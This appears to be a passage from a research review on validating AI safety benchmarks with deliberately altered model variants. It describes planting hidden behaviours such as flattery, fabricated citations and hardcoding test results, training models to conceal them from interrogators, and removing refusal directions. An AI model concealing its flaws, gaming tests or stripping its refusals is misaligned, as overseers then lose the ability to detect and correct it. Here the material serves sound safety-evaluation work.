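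The plan should also specify the measurements, including the independent check on the disposition and what follows if a variant fails it. If a benchmark shows no change in Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, the benchmark is probably not at fault. The plan should list the capability tests and the equivalence margin, which is the largest capability gap at which two variants still count as matched. It should also fix the benchmark's version, judge and scoring formula, which made a large difference for R-Judge.

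Finally, the researchers decide which results would count against the benchmark. In the sycophancy example, suppose they take models from three developers in two sizes, train one version of each to flatter and another to be candid, and repeat the training with three seeds, for 36 runs in total. They might reject the claim if the disposition effect, averaged over runs, is below 10 points, or if the capability effect is more than a third as large as the disposition effect. Other thresholds could be just as reasonable if the researchers choose them before the first run.

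## Making the variants: prompts, edits, fine-tuning and pretraining

The 36 variants in the sycophancy plan could cost very little or more than most research groups can afford, depending on how they are made. Researchers can introduce a disposition at almost any stage, from the pretraining text to the system prompt. Adding it late is cheap and changes little else about the model. Adding it early costs far more, but the disposition then develops along with the rest of the model, as it does in released models, so detecting it is a more realistic test of a benchmark.

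### System prompts

The cheapest way to make a pair of variants is to give one model two different system prompts. Both variants have the same weights (parameters), so neither has knowledge or skill that the other lacks, although a prompt can still stop the model from using what it has. Researchers don't need access to the weights, so they can use this method on commercial models, and they pay only for running the benchmark once per prompt. They can also try many wordings before choosing one.

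The weakness of prompting is that a model told to flatter is following an instruction, whereas a sycophantic released model flatters without being asked. A benchmark that separates the prompted variants can detect flattery in the answers, but it may still miss a tendency to flatter that appears only when a user holds strong views. The difference matters more for deception, because a model that lies on instruction may be openly playing a part and may admit it when asked. Prompted variants are therefore a poor test for any benchmark that questions a model about itself or inspects its internal workings.

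Prompts can also conflict with the benchmark's own instructions. Many agent benchmarks already use the system prompt to describe the available tools and the rules of the task, so the researcher has to combine the two. The control variant should have a neutral prompt of similar length and format, in the same position.

The same prompt can affect one model much more than another. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave two versions of a model a prompt that called for inaccurate and unhelpful medical guidance. On five health and mental-health tests, the ordinary version's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the other version, which had extra training in good behaviour, fell less than half as far, from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt for careful medical guidance raised both scores by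 about 0.09.

### Refusal-direction removal

A large language model represents each piece of text internally as a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. In many chat models, requests the model will refuse differ from requests it will answer along roughly one direction in this space. *Refusal-direction removal*, which papers often call abliteration, suppresses the signal along that direction so that later parts of the model cannot use it to produce a refusal.

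The edit leaves other directions unchanged, and these hold most of the model's information. It also uses no new training examples, so the model doesn't learn new facts or a new style of answering. The edit takes far less computing than training, but the researcher needs the weights, which rules out most commercial models.

This kind of edit suits refusal and little else. It could help settle whether Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 on AgentHarm because it refused harmful tasks or because it failed at them. A researcher could remove the refusal direction from the model and confirm separately that the edited copy accepts harmful requests. If the copy still scores about 0.89, the original score mostly reflects inability, but if the score drops sharply, refusals accounted for much of it.

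The signal may contribute to general caution about harm as well as to refusal, in which case the edited model will differ from the original in two dispositions. A sensible control is to suppress an unrelated direction to a similar extent in another copy, which shows how much any edit of this kind disturbs the model. Suppressing the signal also tends to produce a model very different from the original, so the pair can't show whether a benchmark detects small differences.

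### Fine-tuning: the construction of AuditBench

Fine-tuning can teach a model almost any disposition that researchers can demonstrate or describe. In the largest worked example, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours to test tools for discovering those behaviours. The models are *model organisms*, which means researchers deliberately gave them a known flaw to study it.

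All 56 models start from Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company, Nexus Research. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user or becoming much peppier as the conversation goes on. Others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, or hardcoding the expected results so that code passes the tests for an impossible problem.

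Sheshadri and colleagues left the 70 billion original parameters frozen and trained an *adapter*, a small set of additional numbers that corrects the model's output at many points. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter replaces it, up to a scaling factor, with

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The shared dimension of B and A is the adapter's rank, here 64. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, W has about 67 million entries, while B and A together have about one million, or 1.6%. The low rank means that the correction can move the table's output along at most 64 directions. It keeps training cheap and limits how the model can change, but it does not guarantee that capability stays the same.

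Half of the models learned their behaviour from demonstrations, a method called *transcript distillation*. An automated pipeline first wrote 3,000 scenarios for each behaviour, including borderline ones in which the behaviour should not appear. It turned each scenario into an opening message with several possible follow-ups, then held a short conversation with a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet, which lacks the usual training to refuse. This model had instructions to act as PRISM-4 with the behaviour in question. Llama then learned to produce the assistant's side of these conversations, so that it shows the behaviour without needing the instructions.

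The other half learned from descriptions, by *synthetic-document fine-tuning*. For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering it in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku expanded this into 40,000 documents. Llama then shows the behaviour when its system prompt says that it is PRISM-4, even though the prompt does not mention the behaviour. A safety benchmark that replaces this system prompt with its own may therefore remove the model's cue to act as PRISM-4.

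### Why half the transcripts are ordinary chat

The training set for each transcript-trained model contained 6,000 conversations. Half came from the scenarios, and the other half began with everyday requests from UltraChat, a public collection of chat prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues included the UltraChat conversations to keep the model's behaviour normal on most inputs.

Without such examples, a model has little evidence about when to behave differently. If every training conversation ends with a compliment, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to compliment everyone about everything. A sycophancy benchmark might then detect the variant easily, but the behaviour would also be obvious to anyone who read a couple of its answers. The ordinary conversations, like the borderline scenarios, teach the model when not to show the behaviour. They also give it practice at ordinary assistant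 tasks, which should limit the loss of general ability, although a capability test is needed to confirm this.

Claude also wrote the assistant's replies in the ordinary half of the conversations, so Llama may pick up some of Claude's style and habits whichever behaviour it is learning. A difference between one of these models and the original Llama can therefore reflect both the hidden behaviour and Claude's influence. None of the 56 models is a control trained on ordinary conversations alone. A researcher could make one by training Llama on 6,000 ordinary conversations instead of 3,000.

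Models with other behaviours can partly fill the gap. To test a sycophancy benchmark, one could compare the model that defers to users even when they are wrong with the model that becomes defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Both were trained on the same number of conversations from the same teacher, using adapters of the same size. The defensive model might disagree with users more than usual, so several such comparisons would be safer than one.

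### Training against confession

After the first stage of training, many of the models admitted their behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, on test prompts not used in training, the transcript-trained models confessed about 9% of the time and the document-trained models about 51%. They considered these confessions unrealistic, since a dangerous model might hide its flaw, so they trained the models further in one of two ways.

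Both methods begin with an automated interrogator that tries to extract a confession, for instance through direct questions, role-play or a forced opening to the model's reply. Another model then rewrites the confessions so that they no longer reveal the hidden behaviour. The first method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The second, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Each method adds 1,000 demonstrations of the hidden behaviour so that the model does not lose it while learning to conceal it. The researchers trained the concealment in a second, separate adapter and added it to the first. After KTO, confession rates were about 1% for transcript-trained models and 2% for document-trained ones.

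Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confession. They also trained versions starting from a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B.

Training variants not to confess their goals is useful for validating only some benchmarks. If a benchmark relies on models' answers about their own goals, it should be tested on variants that conceal those goals, because otherwise the test is too easy. For a benchmark that only records what models do, concealment adds a second change besides the intended one, so both variants should use the same method of concealment.

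The two ways of teaching a behaviour also differ in the amount of training. With eight examples per update and one pass through the data, 6,000 transcripts give 750 updates and 40,000 documents give 5,000. A score difference between a transcript-trained and a document-trained model could therefore come from the kind of data or the quantity.

### How tight a fine-tuning control can be

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) shows how much of the training researchers can hold fixed when the examples are simple. Each prompt offers two words, and the label is the word a teacher model picked. The control variants differ only in their labels, which are random in the default control. They use the same prompts in the same order, the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the same number of updates.

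In a random control, some words might appear more often than in the teacher's labels, and the student could learn that difference in frequency. A stricter control reassigns the teacher's own choices among the prompts, so that every word appears exactly as often as before and each prompt still receives one of the two words it offers. The new label differs from the teacher's on half of the prompts. Anything the student learns from the teacher's labels but not from this control must come from which word was paired with which prompt.

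Free-text answers don't allow such an exact exchange, but the same principle applies. In the sycophancy example, the candid and flattering variants should train on the same questions in the same order, with answers of similar length, tone and accuracy except where flattery requires a difference. Otherwise the flattering model may also learn to write longer answers, and a language-model judge may reward or penalise the length.

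The training method is another choice. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate the supplied answers, including features unrelated to the disposition. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, so features that both answers share have less influence. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) built models with demographic biases in clinical reasoning and found that DPO kept them closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did. They argue that makers of model organisms should aim to preserve general capability and natural output as well as produce the target behaviour.

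Even a well-made variant represents only one way of producing its disposition. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared several ways of producing three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. The methods were prompting, DPO, transcripts and synthetic documents. The study also varied whether the quirk's data was mixed with other data, and whether the training took place during the model's regular development or after it. According to its subtitle, interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, "strongly depends on training methodology".

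Benchmarks that score only a model's answers may depend less on the method, but there is reason to think it still affects them. In AuditBench, an automated investigator with various tools identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with supervised training against confession, and in 22.2% of attempts on transcript-trained models with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A benchmark developer who can make only a few fine-tuned variants should probably train the same disposition in two ways before adding a third or fourth disposition.

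### Reinforcement learning with a compute-matched baseline

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. It suits dispositions that people can grade more easily than they can demonstrate, such as planning cautiously or reporting a failure honestly. It takes more work than imitating a fixed set of answers, because the model has to generate many answers during training and the grader has to score them.

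Jagadeesh and colleagues used this method to study whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. They trained the baseline on OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement-learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that mixture with conversations in which the model is rewarded for what they call beneficial traits.

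There are 15 such traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (remaining open to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote each conversation, along with criteria for grading the answer, from a description of one trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one example, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. The criteria reward avoiding a fleet-wide update for a cosmetic gain and, at most, updating a few robots at their chargers in a way that can be reversed.

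The baseline is the control variant here, and it separates the effect of the special 5% from the effect of the other 95%. Jagadeesh and colleagues had no such control in one experiment, which tested whether good behaviour survives later harmful fine-tuning. They compared the trait-trained model with a model from before reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance.

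The researchers trained three more models to test other explanations. To test whether the conversations alone would change the model, they gave the first the same 5% of conversations but had the grader reward general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. The second learned the traits without any conversations about health or science, and they tested it on health. The third learned the traits only from health conversations, and they tested it on other subjects. The second and third models test whether the original model merely learned the topics of the tests.

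The two models may differ in capability even though they were trained with equal computing. The trait-trained model was trained on 5% less of the standard data, and the replacement data might teach useful skills, so the researcher still has to test capability. The models also differ in 15 traits at once. This suits a question about a broad set of safety benchmarks, but if the two models score differently on a deception benchmark, honesty is only one of several possible reasons. A developer who wanted to validate that benchmark could use the same design and reward truthfulness alone.

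Researchers who train a variant towards better behaviour don't have to create or store an unusually harmful model, because the baseline is trained normally and the variant is meant to be safer. The difference between the two may also be less extreme than the difference produced by removing a model's refusal direction.

### Pretraining four models from scratch

Some of a model's dispositions may begin in *pretraining*, the stage that produces the base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to misbehave. They pretrained four models on data that differed only in its text about AI.

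Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Each read about 500 billion tokens of general web text, where a token is a word or part of a word, and then went through *midtraining*, a shorter stage with 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents. The four conditions were:

| Model | Text about AI |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Whatever the web text contained |
| Filtered | Most discussion of AI removed |
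| Misalignment upsampled | Web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems choose a harmful action |
| Alignment upsampled | Web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems choose the acceptable action |

For the filtered model, Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text using a list of blocked terms. They replaced the flagged documents with second copies of some of the remaining ones, so the filtered and unfiltered models were both trained on 500 billion tokens.

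For the two upsampled models, the researchers began with 2,671 test questions, each putting an AI system in a difficult situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. For each question, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents, in forms that included news articles, research papers and film plots. The documents numbered almost 15 million in total, or about 11 billion tokens. The researchers generated no documents for a further 1,503 questions, which they kept to test whether the effect went beyond these situations.

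All four base models then received identical post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. The same post-training can affect different base models differently. Afterwards, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI chose harmful actions less often than the unfiltered model. A researcher using the four as a graded family must therefore measure their order rather than infer it from the training data.

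The cleanest comparison is between the two upsampled models. Both were trained on the same proportion of synthetic text, generated by the same process and describing the same situations, but the AI systems in the documents choose to act differently. Comparing either model with the unfiltered one also includes the effect of training on an extra 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, whatever their subject, because none of the four models was trained on neutral synthetic text instead.

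Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work. That is more than two years on one processor, or a little over three days on 256. At this rate, the 36 runs in the sycophancy plan would take 720,000 hours. Tice and colleagues describe models of this size as well behind the frontier. They lacked the compute to repeat any condition with another random seed, and compensated only in part by varying the wording of the test questions and testing the models at several points during midtraining.

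### Adding the text late

Most of that compute goes to training on web text that is the same for every variant. Tice and colleagues therefore also trained versions that use less compute by sharing a pretrained model and branching off later. In one version, the 500 million synthetic tokens appear only during midtraining. In another, the finished base model is trained on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining to limit forgetting. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, this step takes less than 40 H100 hours.

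Adding the text late changed the base models more than spreading the same kind of text throughout training. Some of the late additions also produced misalignment that survived post-training, which the full-length run had not. Late addition takes less compute and may also be the better way to make an unsafe variant. The branches also share nearly all of their training, so their capabilities have less opportunity to diverge.

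Small groups can reduce the cost further with adapters. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes using them to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on synthetic documents about compassion. The paper warns that this material may have an unusually strong effect on the model because it comes last in training.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying a model's motive while keeping its practice at the task the same. The models act as dispatchers who must choose one of five ships for a trading run. The researchers trained one version on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, a second on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and a control on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. All three then received the same instruction training and the same 8,192 dispatching examples,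 in which the most profitable choice was always the one the charter required.

The two versions chose differently only in new cases, where profit and the charter conflicted. In a model of roughly 110 billion parameters, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 later training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, those figures fell to 13% and 46%, despite midtraining on 190 million tokens. Anyone who makes variants this way needs to keep the later training identical and check it for examples that happen to favour one side. Model size matters too, since midtraining had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount tested.

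O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to make misbehaviour depend on an invented marker that the model had never seen. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of text in which AI systems behave unsafely when the marker is present and normally otherwise, along with another 300 million tokens repeated from earlier pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the marker in the system prompt.

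If the switch worked perfectly, one set of weights would provide both a safe and an unsafe variant, combining the main advantage of a prompt with a disposition that came from training. In practice, prompts that only resembled the training prompts brought back some of the misbehaviour, and the results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. The control also matches less closely than the one Baines and colleagues used. It had the same later training and system prompt wording, but no midtraining on unrelated text to replace the missing 600 million tokens.

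### Released sets and the choice of route

Benchmark developers may not have to build their own variants. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the AuditBench models, including the Qwen versions, along with the training data and the code that generated it. Tice and colleagues have released a set of models with matched architectures, and O'Brien and colleagues have published their models as a collection. Testing a benchmark on these models costs no more than testing it on any other open model of the same size. But the researchers built them to study other questions, so the available dispositions and controls may not be the ones needed to test the benchmark's claim.

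However researchers make the variants, only the model should change between runs. Gautam and colleagues designed their auditing tool, SimpleAudit, to allow this. Users can swap the target model while keeping the scenarios, grading criteria, questioning model and judge the same, and the tool saves these settings with the results.

| Purpose | Route | Main cost | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot a comparison, or test a model whose weights are unavailable | System prompts | Running the benchmark once per prompt | The model is following an instruction, and its strength varies between models |
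| Tell refusal apart from inability | Refusal-direction removal | Little computing, but access to the weights | The edit may also reduce general caution |
| Test for a specific disposition that people can demonstrate, such as sycophancy | Fine-tuning on transcripts mixed with ordinary chat | Several thousand conversations and an adapter for each variant | The model may also learn the teacher's style |
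| Test for a disposition that the model knows only from descriptions | Synthetic-document fine-tuning | Tens of thousands of documents for each variant | The disposition may depend on the persona named in the system prompt |
| Test for a disposition that is easier to grade than to demonstrate | Reinforcement learning with a compute-matched baseline | A full training run for each variant and control | Equal computing does not ensure equal capability |
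| Vary a motive before the model learns its task | Midtraining or continued pretraining | Up to about a billion tokens for each variant | A few conflicting examples in later training can reverse the effect |
| Study dispositions that form together with the model's knowledge | Pretraining from scratch, or a released set | About 20,000 H100 hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model | The models are small and there is one run for each condition |

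## Checking that the intended disposition changed, and what else changed

A model trained to flatter may not do so, because the training was too weak or a later stage undid it. A *manipulation check* tests whether the intended disposition changed, using a measure independent of the benchmark under study. Experimental psychologists studying whether anxiety impairs memory, for example, might give some participants an alarming task, then check how anxious they feel before drawing conclusions from their memory scores.

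Using the benchmark itself to check that the disposition changed makes the test circular, though it is often the most convenient check. Suppose a team tries several training recipes, keeps the one that most worsens the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark, and then reports that the benchmark can detect a sycophantic model. The team selected the model for its score, so this result was almost guaranteed. If the benchmark scores long answers as flattery, the team will have kept the recipe that lengthens answers most, and the benchmark will separate the variants just as well.

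### Making the check independent

The check should use a different kind of task and a different scorer from the benchmark. If the benchmark is multiple choice, the check could require open-ended answers or have the model carry out a task. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a language model as judge resemble one another whatever their labels, so a check that shares the benchmark's judge may agree with the benchmark only because both reward the same style.

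People should also read some of the transcripts, ideally without knowing which variant wrote them. Reading them can explain a score that would otherwise mislead. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, describes giving a small Qwen model a system prompt full of misaligned principles. The model scored higher on goodness than it did with no prompt. The transcripts show that it refused to play the part, and the judges counted the refusals as good conduct.

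Finally, the check needs questions that the training data did not cover. Otherwise a variant can pass by repeating what it learned about particular situations, even if its behavior has not changed more broadly.

### Questions with and without matching documents

Tice and colleagues pretrained models on text about AI systems and held out some of their test questions from the training data. Each question offers an AI system an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the system is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Some questions were based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the training data included synthetic documents that matched them. The held-out questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents.

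The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The last two columns are for models with no system prompt.

| Text about AI in the training data | Matched, base model | Held-out, base model | Matched, post-trained | Held-out, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text only | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Misalignment text throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
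| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misalignment text in a final billion tokens | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Alignment text throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

Among the base models, the variant trained on alignment text easily passes the check. Its misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out ones. The variant given misalignment text throughout training fails because its misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the matched questions but stayed at 40% on the held-out ones. A researcher using only the matched questions would have accepted this variant, even though the increase did not extend beyond the situations in its training documents.

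The 51% is also hard to interpret because a model that answers at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. So would a model that always picks the first option, since Tice and colleagues presented every question with the options in both orders. A rise from 45% towards 50% could mean that the model is more disposed to choose the misaligned action or that it is less able to distinguish the options. The base models that received the misalignment text late chose the misaligned action 68% and 60% of the time on the held-out questions, which is well above chance, so their results do not have this ambiguity.

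Holding out questions removes only one kind of overlap, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-option format and on similar themes. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues replaced the alignment documents with stories about well-behaved AI characters, which worked much less well. Tice and colleagues suggest that the main reason may be the documents' similarity to the test questions. Testing in another format would show how much of the effect depends on that similarity.

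A manipulation check may not measure what its name suggests, so it also needs validation. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. They confirmed the resulting misalignment with open-ended questions, using GPT-4o to grade the answers. The same models then chose far more misaligned actions on the multiple-choice questions, so two tests with different formats and scorers gave consistent results for models with a known flaw. Tice and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 to answer as a misaligned AI would, and it chose the misaligned action 99% of the time, against less than 1% when told to be helpful, harmless and honest. This shows that a strong model can tell which option is misaligned, though a model with 6.9 billion parameters may find this harder.

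### The reversal after post-training

After identical post-training, the model trained on misalignment text throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered baseline (27% versus 35% on the matched questions, and 19% versus 29% on the held-out ones). The reversal appeared with all four system-prompt settings that Tice and colleagues tried. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they have no firm explanation. The model had already become less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misalignment documents.

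A valid safety benchmark should score this model as safer than the baseline, but a researcher who relied on the label "misaligned" would wrongly conclude that the benchmark had ranked the two models backwards.

The models that received misalignment text late stayed worse than the baseline, but the size of the gap depended on the system prompt. With no system prompt, the model trained on a final billion tokens chose the misaligned action on 39% of the held-out questions, 10 percentage points more than the baseline. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the gap was about 4 points, hardly more than its standard error. The check should therefore use the finished variant and the benchmark's system prompt.

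### What a failed check means for the benchmark

A difference between the variants may show up in the check, the benchmark, both, or neither, and the benchmark's result means something different in each case.

| | Benchmark scores differ | Benchmark scores are the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Check finds the intended change** | Evidence for the benchmark, unless capability or a side effect explains the difference | Evidence against the benchmark, at this strength of disposition |
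| **Check finds no change** | The benchmark responds to something else, or the check is too weak | No evidence about the benchmark |

When a variant fails its check, the validator should first test whether the check could have detected a change, for example by running the check on a model with an obvious form of the disposition. If the check could have detected one, the variant is unsuitable for testing that disposition, and its score should not count for or against the benchmark.

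The validator can then train a stronger variant or, as with the reversed model, relabel the existing one according to how it behaves. Either is reasonable if the validator bases the decision on the check and makes it before seeing any benchmark scores. But choosing the best of several attempts favours those that happened to do well on the check's particular questions. Testing only the chosen variant on a second set of questions corrects for this. The validator should also report how many attempts failed, so that a benchmark developer who wants to repeat the test knows how reliable the recipe is.

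### Measuring behaviour strength in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues needed a check that worked for all 14 of their hidden behaviours. For each one, a language model wrote 50 scenarios in which the behaviour ought to appear and held a short conversation with the variant about each scenario. A language model then scored how strongly the behaviour appeared, on a scale up to 10. Behaviour strength is the share of scenarios that score 5 or more. The researchers compared each variant's behaviour strength with that of the original Llama model, which shows some of the behaviours without being trained to. All 56 variants exceeded the original, even after training not to confess.

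Comparing variants with the original model matters for a behaviour such as flattery, because many chat models already flatter. With 50 scenarios, the measure is too coarse to rank variants of similar strength, since a share of 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points on either side.

The check also remains partly circular because its scenarios, though new, came from the same pipeline as the training transcripts. A model could therefore score well by learning how the behaviour looks in that pipeline's conversations. This concern is weaker for the variants trained on documents, although they too saw 1,000 of these conversations while learning not to confess. A stricter check would use scenarios by another author and a judge that had no part in making the training data.

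The measure also doesn't cover situations where the behaviour should be absent, or faults that nobody planned. To look for such faults, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviour that they had not planted. One fault appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts. Instead of stopping at the end of its answer, the model being tested invented the user's next message and sometimes reacted to it. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO, one of the two methods for training against confession. The cause was a bug in the training data. In about 11% of the KTO examples, the text to imitate was a user's message.

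After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6% of responses in the worst-affected model. They read the few responses the classifier still flagged and found only false alarms. If they had measured only behaviour strength, they could have released models that flattered or concealed as intended but also talked to themselves.

### Training text in unrelated answers

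Variants can also repeat parts of their training text. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, reports how often this happens in the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents. The researchers collected 18,584 completions without a system prompt naming PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in those documents. PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, Nexus, appeared in 15.2% of them. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, which implies that about 6% of all completions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus irrelevantly. About half of these also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model cited PRISM-4's distinctive way of communicating, including its personalised praise.

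Leaks like this can invalidate a comparison in two ways. If an answer mentions an AI system with a habit of flattery, the judge may mark it as sycophantic even though the model has not flattered anyone. An irrelevant passage about PRISM-4 can also make the model fail an item that has nothing to do with its disposition. In both cases, the benchmark separates the variants because of the leaked training text. The simplest precaution is to search the benchmark answers for distinctive names and check whether the result holds without the affected items. A control variant trained on documents about a PRISM-4 with no unusual habits would be a better comparison, since it should leak the same names.

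The 15.2% figure should not be applied to AuditBench as a whole. In reply to the note, one of AuditBench's creators said that their main results used the Llama models, and that they had trained the Qwen versions in a special format without reasoning. That format probably explains the broken reasoning, which Arcadia Alignment also found, but the reply doesn't directly address the leaks. Another commenter thought the wider evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours are more conspicuous than they should be for testing auditing tools.

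Leaks are harder to find when the training text contains no invented names. In a comment on the same note, a group of independent researchers describe a way to search for them using *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens))

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token. The researchers have the variant continue many short openings, then calculate the perplexity of each continuation for the variant and for a reference model. Text that the variant finds ordinary and the reference model finds surprising goes to the top of the list. For many public model organisms, the top 10 or 100 continuations reveal the planted behaviour, and some reproduce training examples word for word.

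The method selects the most revealing continuations from a large number, so it shows that a variant can leak but not how often. A validator can use it to learn what to look for, then count how often the same material appears in the variant's benchmark answers.

### Side effects on other dispositions

Changes in other dispositions don't produce distinctive words that researchers can search for, so they have to be measured. *Side Effects of Character Training* covers 11 variants of one Qwen model, each trained on a list of principles for a different character, such as loving, sarcastic or misaligned. The variants and several other models responded to moral dilemmas, then judged one another's anonymised responses against each list. A statistical model converted the judgements into scores on an Elo-style scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference.

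On average, training on a character raised the model's score for that character by 156 points, or about 2.5 times its original score. But the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Training on goodness added only 15 points to the goodness score, and every other kind of training lowered it, including training to be loving. The paper's explanation is that the original model had already been trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, so its goodness score had much more room to fall than to rise.

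These results come from one base model with 7 billion parameters. The scoring method also assumes that models which follow a set of principles closely are better judges of it, and the paper acknowledges that this assumption may not hold for misalignment. The sarcasm result is still a reason for caution, because a developer could easily choose sarcasm as the style for a control variant, assuming it to be harmless.

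Even training data that contains no bad behaviour can make a model misbehave. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting. One dataset contained advice to choose animals by sex for breeding, and another contained advice to preserve and share research data. The models then applied the same advice to people. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions about gender equality, and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on questions about users' privacy.

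The test questions were deliberately worded like the training questions, so Bakman and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the privacy questions. The rate of misaligned answers fell but stayed well above the original models' rates, even when the paraphrases avoided the words that most encouraged the learned answers. Familiar wording therefore explains only part of the effect.

The trained models each gave misaligned answers at most 2% of the time on the eight general questions commonly used in research on emergent misalignment. A control variant could therefore look unchanged on a general test and still have acquired a specific flaw from harmless-looking data. Adding general safety examples did not reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one, but adding examples of good behaviour in the affected domain did. Researchers should run the manipulation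 check on both the control and the changed variant, and test for any disposition that the control data might plausibly affect.

### Laying out the results as a matrix

With trained dispositions as rows and measured ones as columns, the matrix proposed earlier for benchmarks can also hold the results of these checks. The diagonal cells show whether each variant passed its own check, and the off-diagonal cells show what else changed. The results that Bakman and colleagues report for Llama-3.2-3B, as percentages of misaligned answers, fit this layout:

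| Training data | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 25.8 |
| Animal breeding | **43.6** | 8.9 | 20.9 |
| Preserving and sharing data | 5.3 | **31.2** | 18.2 |
| Descriptions of dangerous acts | 4.6 | 13.0 | **31.4** |

The table is best read down the columns first, because every number in a column comes from the same test. The highest figure in each column is on the diagonal, so all three kinds of training had the expected effect. The size of the effect depends on which models are used for comparison. The variant trained on dangerous acts had a rate of misaligned answers about physical safety 5.6 points higher than the original model's, but about 12 points higher than the average of the other two trained variants, which had improved on this test. Those two variants are the better comparison because they had a similar amount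 of fine-tuning.

In the same row, training on dangerous acts raised misaligned answers about privacy by 10.6 points compared with the original, almost twice its effect on physical safety. The variant would therefore be a poor choice for testing whether a benchmark responds to physical safety in particular. However, misaligned answers about privacy rose for every trained variant, so fine-tuning in general may account for part of the increase. In the Qwen models the corresponding figure was only 3% or 4%, so a matrix for one starting model cannot be used for another.

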